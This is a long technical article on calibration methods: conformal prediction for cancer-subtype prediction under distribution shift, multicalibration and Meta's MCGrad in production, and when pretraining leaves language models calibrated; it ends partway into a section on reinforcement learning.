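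No useful method can achieve that for every distribution when features are continuous. Barber and colleagues restate a known theorem that intervals for a numerical outcome, such as blood pressure, would need infinite average length for almost every patient. As with the borrowers who each had a different score, the data can't rule out that patients with exactly these features all have squamous cell carcinoma, or that they all have adenocarcinoma. The set would therefore have to include each subtype with probability at least 95%, and hence both at least 90% of the time.

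The TRUECAM preprint writes its guarantee as a probability conditional on the new patient's slides, which literally means coverage for each patient. The method guarantees only marginal coverage.

One way to get 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell on one such subgroup, its error rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical outcomes, no distribution-free method can do much better than this crude solution. The 99.5% target would need at least 199 calibration patients and would usually produce much larger prediction sets than a 95% overall target.

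The result is so discouraging because it covers every possible subgroup, including arbitrary collections of dissimilar patients. If the hospital names a few groups in advance, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each. Even this takes more data than TRUECAM had. In TCGA, 98 of the 941 patients belong to racial groups that the team combined as "Others", so a calibration set of 100 contains about 10 of them. That is fewer than the 19 needed for a 95% target, and everyone in the group would get both subtypes. Zhang and colleagues report that TRUECAM narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial groups, but this is an empirical result with no guarantee behind it. (Calibrating probabilities within groups is a separate problem, which Meta faces in its production models.)

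### Coverage for each cancer type

An overall guarantee also doesn't ensure coverage for each diagnosis. The two lung subtypes are about equally common in TCGA, but PolyU says the framework extends to a task with 46 classes of cancer. A cancer that accounts for 1% of cases could be missing from every prediction set that should include it, and overall coverage could still be 95%.

The standard solution is to calibrate a separate threshold for each class, using only patients who have that cancer. The rank argument then applies among patients with the same diagnosis, so coverage holds for each class separately. With a 95% target, each class needs at least 19 labelled patients, or 874 for 46 classes, and keeping the prediction sets small takes many more.

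*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) addresses classes with no calibration cases, which are common because training uses up most examples of rare classes. Some existing methods give such a class an infinite threshold, which adds it to every prediction set, while others use the threshold shared by all classes. The new method predicts a threshold from the classifier's weights, on the reasoning that a class whose weights are close to those of many others is easily confused with them and needs a looser threshold.

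For one held-out class of images, coverage rose from 0.658 to 0.750, compared with 0.803 for an ideal correction that uses the test labels. Coverage of the worst held-out class improved by about 6 points on average. Octadion and colleagues prove only marginal coverage, and only over the classes for which they had labels, so the improvement for a held-out class isn't guaranteed. They also found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per class, even the ideal correction showed no measurable improvement. A hospital with few cases of a rare cancer therefore can't easily check whether its prediction sets cover that cancer.

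### Patients and image points

Exchangeability has to hold for the units that the method scores. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* (2026), Brodeur, Charest and Archambault work with a radiotherapy model that predicts radiation dose on a grid of about two million points. Fifty calibration patients supply tens of millions of errors, but errors within one patient tend to rise and fall together. A new patient's points are not exchangeable with the pooled points of those fifty, so the theorem doesn't cover a threshold set from the pooled errors.

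The method instead gives each patient one score. If that score is the patient's largest error anywhere in the body, the intervals contain the true dose at every point for at least 90% of patients. In tests on 50 further patients, repeated over 25 random splits, they did so for 91% of patients on average. But the intervals were typically 44 to 56 gray wide, on a scale of 0 to 80. A score that ignores the worst tenth of each patient's points reduced the width to about 18 gray, but weakened the guarantee to covering at least 90% of points in at least 90% of patients.

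TRUECAM's guarantee for patients meets this requirement because the method averages a patient's tiles and slides before computing a score. Zhang and colleagues also report prediction sets for single tiles. The theorem doesn't apply to scores pooled across tiles, because tiles from one slide share a patient, stain and scanner.

Slides from patients at one hospital also share stains and scanners. A developer with data from many hospitals could treat each hospital as one unit and score it by the threshold that would have covered 95% of its patients. With nine hospitals, the highest of the nine thresholds would have a 90% probability of covering at least 95% of patients at a tenth hospital, if the ten hospitals are exchangeable. A developer with data from only one or two hospitals needs another method for handling a new hospital.

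### Weighting the old hospital's patients

The lender could correct for a changed mix of applicants by weighting its old labels. A hospital can do the same under covariate shift, where the mix of slides changes but slides that look alike have the same chance of each subtype at both hospitals. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, uses the ratio of new to old frequency as the weights when setting the conformal threshold.

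In the rank argument, the weights change only the probability that a given slide is the new patient's, which is now proportional to the slide's weight rather than fixed at 1/100. The threshold is therefore the smallest score such that calibration patients scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new patient's weight.

Suppose an older scanner produced a fifth of the slides at the old hospital and produces three-fifths at the new one. Slides from that scanner get a weight of 3, and the others get 0.5. Suppose also that 20 of the 99 calibration slides, including all the hardest ones, came from the older scanner. For a new patient scanned on it, the total weight is 60 + 39.5 + 3 = 102.5. With α = 0.1, the combined weight of the new slide and the calibration slides above the threshold can be at most a tenth of that, or 10.25. Only two hard slides can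 therefore be above the threshold, which rises from the 90th smallest score to the 97th.

As in the credit case, the guarantee requires exact weights, which nobody knows for tissue images. A hospital can estimate them from unlabelled slides by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' slides apart, but errors in the estimated weights cause errors in the coverage. If a new stain makes every slide look different from the old ones, the calibration slides all have a weight of zero. The method then puts both subtypes in every set, which keeps the guarantee but makes the predictions useless.

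Covariate shift is also the wrong assumption if the new hospital treats a higher proportion of squamous cancers but each subtype looks the same as before. In that case the class thresholds described above work without weights, because 95% coverage for each subtype gives at least 95% coverage for any mixture of the two. Only labels from the new hospital can show which of these assumptions is right, if either is.

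### How much coverage a shift can cost

Even when no correction is available, the loss of coverage can be bounded. The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. One such event is that the set contains the true subtype, so if the distance between the old and new hospitals' patients is d, coverage at the new hospital is at least 1 − α − d. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), by the same four statisticians, proves a general version in which every calibration case can come from a different distribution. The analyst can fix weights in advance to favour the cases expected to be most like the new one, and the bound on the loss is then a weighted average of distances.

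One of TRUECAM's experiments came close to this worst case. It mixed slides from lung cancer patients with slides from an equal number of patients who had other cancers, mostly of the bladder. The distance between the calibration population and this mixture is 0.5, so with a 95% target the bound allows coverage as low as 45%. Measured coverage was 47.8%. It could hardly have been higher, because no set of lung subtypes is right for a bladder tumour. Only the lung half of the mixture could be covered, and 95% of that half is 47.5% of the whole.

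The bound is less useful for a new scanner. If software can always identify which hospital a slide came from, the distance is 1 and the bound is uninformative, even if the model works equally well at both hospitals. The distance between the two distributions of scores also gives a valid bound and would be a fairer measure. But estimating it requires labelled patients from the new hospital, which could use them to recalibrate instead.

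### Removing unfamiliar slides

TRUECAM is meant to prevent such failures by rejecting unfamiliar slides before the model classifies them. With Inception-v3, it measures the model's uncertainty about a patient's tiles and rejects the patient if that uncertainty exceeds a cutoff. Coverage returned to about 95% as the cutoff became strict enough to reject nearly all patients with other cancers. But a cutoff that rejected 99% of them also rejected 39% of the lung cancer patients.

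The guarantee still holds for patients who pass the filter if the hospital fixes the cutoff in advance and applies it to both calibration patients and new patients, because those who pass are still exchangeable with each other. This leaves about 61 calibration patients instead of 100. If the hospital filters only the new patients, the original threshold no longer matches the people who remain, and up to 5%/0.61, or about 8%, of the lung patients who pass could get a set without their subtype. The guarantee doesn't cover rejected patients in either case.

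The filter also lets through 1% of the slides showing other cancers. If other cancers were ten times as common as lung cancers among the submitted slides, they would make up about 14% of the slides that passed, and coverage would be at most about 82%. Zhang and colleagues compensate with conformal risk control, which here enlarges the prediction sets until average coverage reaches the target on data that include other cancers. They report coverage close to 95% over a broad range of mixtures of lung and other cancers.

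This correction raises coverage for lung patients to make up for the rest, where failure is certain, so it can reach 95% overall only if other cancers make up less than 5% of the slides that pass. It also assumes that unfamiliar slides at the hospital will be of the same kinds, and in the same proportion, as those in the calibration data. According to the preprint, unexpected inputs could get past a cutoff that caught everything in testing. A guarantee that holds under arbitrary changes would need a method that keeps adjusting its threshold as diagnoses come in.

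### Calibrating at the new hospital

The most dependable remedy is to label some patients at the new hospital and recalibrate on them. Zhang and colleagues did this with a second US collection, the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), which has 1,306 slides from 416 patients. They kept the models trained on TCGA, calibrated on 100 CPTAC patients and tested on the other 316. Coverage met the target at all three error levels they tried.

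The shift led to more abstentions instead. At the 99% target, the version without the tile filter gave a correct single answer for about 66 of the 316 patients (21%), compared with about 36% on TCGA (both figures again follow from the preprint's comparisons). Removing the most unfamiliar CPTAC slides made the sets smaller, but the team could not identify the cause of the shift.

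## Calibration within subgroups on Meta's production models

Engineers can calibrate a model separately for each group if they know which groups matter, but many at Meta struggled to say which did, according to *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, MCGrad, searches for groups of cases whose scores are wrong and corrects them. It is now part of hundreds of production models and makes over a million predictions a second. However, the proofs behind it assume conditions that these models don't meet, and the published production tests didn't measure calibration within groups.

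### Calibrated overall and wrong in each group

Suppose a model predicts whether a user will click on a notification. Half of the users are new. The model gives a score of 0.2 to half of the new users and half of the existing users, and a score of 0.6 to everyone else.

| Score | Click rate, new users | Click rate, long-standing users | Click rate, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
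| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The calibration curve lies exactly on the diagonal, yet every score is off by 0.1 in both groups. Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression can't fix this because their only input is the score, so a new user and a long-standing user who both score 0.2 would get the same output.

Calibrating the two groups separately solves this example, but real groups overlap. Suppose that, among users who score 0.2, the click rate is 0.1 for new users on phones and long-standing users on computers, and 0.3 for new users on computers and long-standing users on phones. If all four combinations are equally common, the score matches the average click rate for new users, long-standing users, phone users and computer users, but it is off by 0.1 for every combination.

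*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stronger requirement called multicalibration. A model is multicalibrated with tolerance ε for a collection of groups if, in every group, the true rate at each score is within ε of that score, with exceptions allowed for a fraction ε of the group. Nobody can achieve this for every conceivable group, since one such group is the users who will click. The collection therefore contains only groups that a simple rule can pick out from the available data, such as a combination of four attributes.

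### Correcting one group and score range at a time

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs a list of groups and works as follows.

1. Start with a score of 1/2 for everyone.
2. Divide the scores into narrow ranges and go through every combination of group and range, such as new users who score between 0.15 and 0.25. Skip combinations with too few people.
3. Compare the average score in each combination with the rate of the outcome. If the gap is too large, shift all the scores in that combination by the gap.
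4. Repeat until a full pass finds nothing to correct, then replace the scores in each range with their average.

To score a new case, the software replays the stored corrections in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

A correction for new users also changes the scores of some phone users and may undo an earlier correction for them, so it isn't obvious that this process ever ends. But every correction brings the scores as a whole closer to the true probabilities. If a person's true probability exceeds their score by d, shifting the score by g changes the squared distance from d² to (d − g)², a reduction of 2gd − g². Within the combination being corrected, d averages g, so the average reduction is 2g² − g² = g². A correction to a share β of the population therefore lowers the mean squared distance across the whole population by βg².

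That distance is at most 0.25 at the start, because no probability is more than 0.5 away from 1/2, and it can't fall below zero. If every correction involves at least 0.1% of the population and a gap of at least 0.1, each lowers the distance by at least 0.00001, so there can be at most 25,000 corrections. The limit is higher when the rates are estimated from data, but the argument is the same. Each correction also reduces the squared error, so multicalibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

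The maximum number of corrections doesn't depend on the number of groups, but the running time does, because every pass checks every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm's running time must grow as some power of the number of groups. A faster method has to use some structure in the groups or risk missing some of them.

### What the sample bound assumes about the groups

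The algorithm sees outcomes only for a sample, so the proof also has to show that the corrections hold for new cases. When the score ranges have width ε, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (ε^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the share of the population in the smallest group (the full logarithm also contains ε, γ and the failure probability). The bound assumes a finite list of groups, fixed before anyone looks at the labels, with none smaller than γ. It also assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the population.

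The number of labels grows slowly with the number of groups, because going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the logarithm. It grows faster with precision. Halving ε multiplies the number of labels by about 45, and halving γ multiplies it by about 2.8. With ε and γ both at 0.1, the denominator alone gives 10 million labels, before accounting for the logarithm and the theorem's unspecified constant.

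This is partly because the algorithm reuses labels. In the credit case, the bin edges depended only on the scores, but here the labels determine each correction, which in turn determines which cases the algorithm groups together next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with differential privacy, adding noise to the statistics the algorithm computes from the data so that no single label can influence them much. They prove that the estimates then remain accurate for new cases.

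Later work has reduced the dependence on the error to an inverse cube, which *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes is the best possible rate for finite classes. That rate usually refers to an error averaged over the whole population, so small groups need a much stricter target. If a group contains 1% of people, scores that are off by 0.5 for every member add only 0.005 to the average.

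### How MCGrad finds the groups

With MCGrad, the user names features, such as age and country, and the method uses decision trees to find the subgroups that need adjustment. A tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions about their features, and all cases in the same leaf get the same adjustment. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.

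MCGrad gives the trees the model's current score as an extra feature. A tree can then split on both whether a user is new and whether the score is below 0.25, so its leaves resemble the older algorithm's combinations of group and score range.

1. Split the labelled data at random into a training part and a validation part, and convert the original model's scores to log-odds, as Platt scaling does.
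2. Fit boosted trees on the training part, with the current score as an extra feature, and add their output to the log-odds.
3. Multiply the new log-odds by a single constant chosen to minimize log loss. Boosting deliberately takes small steps, so the result usually needs stretching by slightly more than 1, and trees would need many splits to imitate that multiplication.
4. Convert the result back to a score, use it as the new extra feature, and repeat from step 2.
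5. Stop when log loss on the validation part no longer falls. Refit the best number of rounds on all the labelled data, or keep the original model if even the first round made it worse.

A leaf of low-scoring cases may contain no positive outcomes by chance, and the trees would then push its scores towards zero. To guard against this, MCGrad also requires the sum of s(1 − s) over the cases in a leaf to be at least 20, where s is a case's score. A leaf needs 80 cases if they all score 0.5, but about 2,000 if they all score 0.01.

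The rounds are necessary because each one removes errors among cases that had similar scores before it, but it also changes the scores, and multicalibration applies to cases with similar new scores.

### What the proofs cover

This mismatch disappears if a round leaves every score unchanged. Tax and colleagues use this to bound the multicalibration error on the training data by how much the next round would change the scores, together with how far that round's trees fall short of the best possible fit. They also prove that the training loss never rises from one round to the next. But they don't prove that the score changes shrink to zero, so their guarantee holds only if the rounds converge. Early stopping can also end the process long before the rounds converge.

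Five of the same researchers have since published a convergence proof. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each round's fit is accurate enough, the smallest change among the first T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The bound on the training error shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof for log loss, which MCGrad uses, omits the rescaling in step 3.

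They also bound the error on new cases, which is the error users care about. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is (p/n)^(1/6), where n is the number of labels and p is the number of components, such as trees, that boosting can choose from. With a thousand components and a billion labels, the bound is 0.1. It requires i.i.d. data, an exact fit in every round, no rescaling, and components whose output changes gradually with the score. The output of an ordinary decision tree jumps at every split, so the bound doesn't cover MCGrad as Meta runs it.

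In experiments on five regression datasets, training error fell steadily with more rounds, but held-out error fell and then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. Held-out error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. More rounds bring the model closer to the condition in the proof but can make it worse on new cases.

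*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026), an independent analysis, proves a guarantee for the worst group under a similar procedure. The guarantee requires trees that can shift the scores of any group within any score range. The user must also round the final scores to a limited set of values, which MCGrad doesn't do. Without that rounding, the calibration error can be arbitrarily large, for the same reason that scores of 0.74 and 0.76 could hide a large error in the earlier example.

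The analysis also assumes that each round finds nearly the best correction available. Practical tree-building algorithms choose one split at a time, which can fail in the example with phones and computers. Splitting by device alone or by length of membership alone reveals no error there, so neither would improve the predictions as a first split.

### Measuring multicalibration error

Tax and colleagues measure success with a metric that Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring multi-calibration*. For each group, the metric divides the cutoff calibration error in the sample (the largest gap over any range of scores) by the standard deviation that the group's average outcome would have from chance alone if the scores were right. The multicalibration error is the largest of these ratios.

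The metric therefore measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration more than the size of the miscalibration. In the first example, the new users' scores are all 0.1 too high. With 10,000 new users, the standard deviation is √(0.2/10,000) ≈ 0.0045, so the multicalibration error is about 22. With 100, the error is only about 2, close to the average of 1.6 that a calibrated model would get for a single group in a large sample. The raw numbers are useful for comparing methods on the same dataset, but not for comparing results across datasets of different sizes.

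The maximum also covers only the groups the analyst checks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* proves that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated model.

### Results on public datasets

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, ranging from about 11,000 medical-survey records to 3.2 million census records, with a logistic regression as the original model each time. The table shows the average reduction in the regression's multicalibration error, first for a large collection of groups built from all the features, then for fewer than 15 groups per dataset that the researchers chose in advance.

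| Method | Groups from all features | Named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| One round of small boosted trees, given the named groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, given the named groups | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad's wide lead on the large collection of groups defined from all features comes largely from its access to those features, while two of the methods it was compared with could correct only the named groups. The appendix includes a variant of MCGrad that apparently used only the features that define the named groups. On most of the larger datasets, this variant did about as well on the large collection as the single round of boosted trees did. On the named groups, the single round nearly matched MCGrad.

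Limiting MCGrad to one round more than doubled its multicalibration error on six datasets. MCGrad was also faster at prediction, taking about 20 microseconds per case with 1,000 groups, compared with roughly 1,300 for the single round of boosted trees and 5,000 for the older algorithm.

### Results in production

Meta's Looper platform runs live tests that compare a new version of a model with the one in use. Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 27 Looper models, all of them boosted trees that already used Platt scaling. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of them, and Meta put those 24 versions into production. This is strong evidence that MCGrad is useful, because the original models were good and the tests used live traffic. But the reported gains are mainly in how well the models separate positive from negative cases. Brier scores were available for only three models and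 improved by 0.5%, 1.6% and 7.2%.

On a second platform, the team compared evaluation results with and without MCGrad in two periods. The table shows the change in the binned estimate of calibration error, where a negative number is an improvement.

| | First period, 120 models | Second period, 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Models that improved | 86% | 86% |
| Median change | −54% | −58% |
| Change at the 90th percentile | +8% | +26% |

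In the second period, the estimate worsened by 26% or more for about one model in ten. Some of these models may have started with a tiny error, so a small absolute change would be a large percentage change.

The 86% figure is also less impressive than it looks. Tax and colleagues describe the platform's models as uncalibrated, so Platt scaling or isotonic regression might have improved many of them too. The binned estimate pools all cases, so a model like the one in the first example would score perfectly. Tax and colleagues conclude that MCGrad can improve multicalibration in real-world models, but none of the production results include multicalibration error.

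### When training and test data come from different populations

Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse in the first period. They attribute most of these results to mistakes by the engineers who specified the data. In some cases the training and test sets clearly came from different populations, and in others only the training set had sample weights.

Leaving sample weights out of an evaluation can make a well-calibrated model look badly miscalibrated. Suppose 1% of cases are positive, and an engineer saves space by keeping all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives. Giving each remaining negative a weight of 10 restores the 1% rate in training. If the test set is sampled the same way but not weighted, its positive rate is about 9%, so a perfectly calibrated model appears to be off by 8 percentage points.

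Both kinds of mistake violate the i.i.d. assumption, and MCGrad's safeguard, early stopping, can't detect either. It checks each round on a random part of the engineer's training data. If all of that data comes from the wrong population, the validation part does too, and early stopping will keep corrections that do harm elsewhere. The rule that MCGrad never makes a model worse therefore applies only to cases like those in its training data. Tax and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguard may not be enough when the relationship between features and outcomes changes over time.

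These errors occurred in production models at a company with considerable expertise, and they were found because someone investigated bad results. A similar mistake that left the metrics unchanged or improved them would have escaped this check. The paper doesn't give the sample size or explain the larger losses in the second period, so it doesn't show how often the assumption fails.

Multicalibration protects against changes in the proportions of the groups. If new users grow from 50% to 80% of those the original model scores at 0.2, the click rate at that score falls from 0.2 to 0.14, and the model is no longer calibrated overall. A model that gives new users 0.1 and long-standing users 0.3 stays calibrated as long as the click rates within each group don't change.

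### Whether ordinary training is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) object in *When is multicalibration post-processing necessary?* that multicalibration uses labels that could have gone into training a better model. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon's summary of the paper's results, on some benchmarks a model calibrated with an ordinary method, such as isotonic regression, was better multicalibrated than one trained on less data so that the rest could be used for explicit multicalibration.

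The termination argument helps to explain why. If a combination of group and score range holds a share β of the population and its scores are off by g, correcting them reduces squared error by βg². Suppose a model could have represented any such correction, and training brought it within 0.0001 of the lowest squared error it could reach. Then no combination with 1% of the population can be off by more than 0.1, but one with 0.01% could be off by any amount. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove a result of this kind in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, but the result doesn't identify which groups a particular network covers.

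Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues, because isotonic regression achieved little on the public datasets. But a logistic regression can't represent most corrections for combinations of features. Adding boosted trees makes it more powerful, and training boosted trees from the start might have brought much of the same benefit.

The Looper tests are better evidence on this point, since the original models were already boosted trees and MCGrad still improved most of them. Their weakness is the comparison with Platt scaling, which may be easy to beat. In one test by Guy and colleagues on a boosted-tree model of census data, isotonic regression reduced a measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.41.

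The objection is strongest when labels are scarce and the original model is flexible. Meta's results suggest that MCGrad is worth trying on large datasets even when the original model is good, but they don't show that it improves calibration within groups more than isotonic regression would. A test of that would need to use boosted trees as the original model, give both methods the same total number of labels, and measure multicalibration error on new cases.

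## When training alone should leave a language model calibrated

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, produces what developers call a base model. During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model to lower its log loss on the token that follows. There is an argument that this should leave the model's probabilities nearly calibrated, even though the procedure doesn't aim at calibration and uses no calibration set. The argument combines a theorem with a claim about where training ends, and later training can make that claim false.

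### Why a low loss isn't enough

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper losses, so the true probabilities minimize them. A model that reached the lowest loss of all possible predictors would therefore be calibrated. But training only searches a restricted family of models, and the best member of that family can be badly miscalibrated, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*

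Their example has one feature, x. Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true rate of positives is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The best logistic regression is a smooth curve that predicts a probability of about 0.81 just below x = 1, where the true rate is 0.5. A logistic regression can also predict 0.5 for every case, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

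Replacing every score between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5 would lower the loss further, but logistic regression can't represent that correction. A more flexible model could, and if its training had found all such corrections, it would be calibrated even with a loss far above the minimum.

### The two-sided bound

Błasiok and colleagues make this precise with the post-processing gap. It is the largest reduction in squared error that anyone could get by shifting each score by an amount that depends only on the score and changes no faster than the score does. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, the largest average of outcome minus score under gradually changing weights, here between −1 and 1. For every model and every distribution,

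(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

The proof resembles the one that limits the number of corrections in multicalibration. Let w(s) be the weight that produces the smooth calibration error, and call that error c. Shifting every score by c × w(s) changes the squared error by

−2c² + c² × E[w(s)²],

which is a reduction of at least c² because w(s)² is at most 1. For the other side, any allowed shift is itself an allowed weight, so it can reduce the squared error by at most 2c.

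If no gradual adjustment to a model's predictions would lower its squared error by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Language models are trained on log loss, for which the adjustments apply to the log-odds. Their smooth calibration error is at most √(gap/2), where the gap is the most that any such adjustment could lower the log loss.

The theorem doesn't bound the calibration error itself. In the earlier example with scores of 0.74 and 0.76, the smooth calibration error is about 0.009, but the calibration error is 0.385.

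### Whether training ends in the right place

The bound holds for any model, but it is useful only if the gap is small, which depends on where training stopped. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a deep network could make any gradual adjustment with a few more layers. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, training should already have made it, or the developers would have added the layers.

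They prove this only for an idealized procedure that minimizes squared error plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity. If an adjustment adds at most one unit, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. They speculate that the algorithms used in practice behave similarly.

Calibration depends on the model's loss on new data. Developers trained earlier image classifiers on small datasets until the models fitted the labels almost perfectly. Their test loss was then much higher than their training loss, and many of them were overconfident. Large language models often train on each text only once, so their training and test losses are nearly the same.

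An analyst can test the premise with fresh labelled cases by fitting an adjustment on one half and checking whether it lowers the loss on the other. If the loss falls by more than chance would explain, the model is miscalibrated. If it doesn't, a different adjustment might still lower it. Ruling out every gradual adjustment amounts to estimating the smooth calibration error directly, so the theorem doesn't reduce the number of labels the analyst needs. It is more useful for predicting which models will be calibrated.

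### Calibrated text can contain false statements

Calibration can mean several things for a model that writes text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a weak version that compares the model's answers with its training text. For questions about people's birthdays, which each have 364 wrong answers, the comparison uses the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. The calibration term δ is the difference between the share of the model's answers that are in this set and the share of answers in the training text that are.

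If 90% of the model's answers belong to the set but only 70% of those in the text do, δ is 0.2, and the model is putting too much probability on these high-probability answers. Suppose we multiply their probabilities by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so a factor slightly below 1 would lower the loss. The slope at s = 1 always has size δ. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end pretraining with δ close to zero.

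A model can easily have a small δ without having learned anything. For example, a model that gives every answer the same probability has δ = 0, because no answer exceeds the threshold.

Kalai and colleagues use δ to explain why base models produce false statements. They assume that birthdays follow no pattern, that the training text has no errors, and that users ask about the same mix of people. The singleton rate is the share of the N training examples that give the only birthday in the data for that person. With probability at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

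error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6·log N)/√N − δ.

The singleton rate estimates how often a new example will be about someone the model has never seen, a method of estimation that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the training examples are singletons, about a fifth of new examples will give dates for unfamiliar people. A model that matches the text will also give dates for them, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

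Kalai and colleagues summarize this as an error rate of at least 20%, but the theorem's bound is slightly lower. With δ = 0, the bound is 18% for 100 million training examples and 7.7% for one million, and it is uninformative for 100,000.

Under this result, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy can still avoid making false statements. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" about everyone it has never seen and otherwise matches the text. It makes no errors, but its δ is about 0.2 because the text gives dates where the model gives none. The model is miscalibrated only as an imitation of its training text, so a user who wants to know how often its answers are right needs a different measure.

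### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group a model's answers by meaning before measuring calibration, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. The resulting measure is closer to what a user wants than token-level calibration.

1. Ask the model the same question 50 times, sampling from its probabilities without adjustment.
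2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, with the help of a second language model where necessary.
3. Take the largest group as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 as the confidence.
4. Repeat for many questions and compare the confidence with how often the answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove an exact version of the earlier theorem. A model's confidence is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if its log loss can't be reduced by adjusting the probability of its most common answer by an amount that depends on its confidence in that answer.

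But such an adjustment is hard for a language model to make because it writes one token at a time. Suppose that when 70% of a model's answers agree, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. For the question about France, the correction would multiply the probability of every "Paris" answer by about 0.64 and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose also that an answer opening with "Paris" always means Paris, one opening with "Rome" never does, and one opening with "It's" does so 70% of the time. The correction then lowers the probability of opening with "Paris" by 14%, raises that of "Rome" by a third, and leaves that of "It's" unchanged. To make these changes, the model has to predict, before it writes anything, how likely each opening is to lead to the answer Paris.

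Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration under three conditions:

- The model trained on log loss.
- The questions resemble its training data.
- It can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers are right.

The paper doesn't prove that these conditions are sufficient. It fully proves only the link between calibration and loss. It proves weaker statements in place of two other claims: that pretraining makes every easily learned adjustment, and that the adjustment needed for calibration is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers. The paper calls the overall claim heuristic, so the claim is a prediction, not a calibration guarantee.

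### How the predictions held up

The team ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Instruction-tuned models are base models that developers have trained further to follow requests.

| Model and style of answer | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
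| Base model, short answer or one sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base model, step-by-step reasoning | Calibration can fail | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned model, any style | Calibration can fail | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

Among the base models that answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. This fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers but not to answer correctly.

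Step-by-step reasoning breaks the third condition, because the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. The resulting underconfidence comes partly from how the method defines confidence. If 60% of a model's solutions agree on an answer and the rest give various other answers, the confidence is 0.6, but on school mathematics the most common answer is almost always right.

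A more direct test checked the third condition. For five sizes of one base model and three styles of answer, the researchers trained a small add-on to produce the model's final answers without the reasoning. Calibration error was low where the add-on closely matched the model's distribution of answers. The match was poor and the error high when the models answered step by step, and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to predict calibration on unlabelled questions. However, the results cover only 15 combinations of model size and answer style, all on one dataset.

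The error measure also smooths over confidence differences of about 0.05, and a model with a measured error of 0.02 could have a distance to calibration of up to 0.07 (by the lower of the two definitions, which uses only scores and outcomes). Nakkiran and colleagues expect different results on questions built around common misconceptions. Such questions don't match the training data in the way the theory requires, so miscalibration on them would be consistent with the theory.

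### What reinforcement learning changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to make its answers more useful. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one isn't a proper loss.

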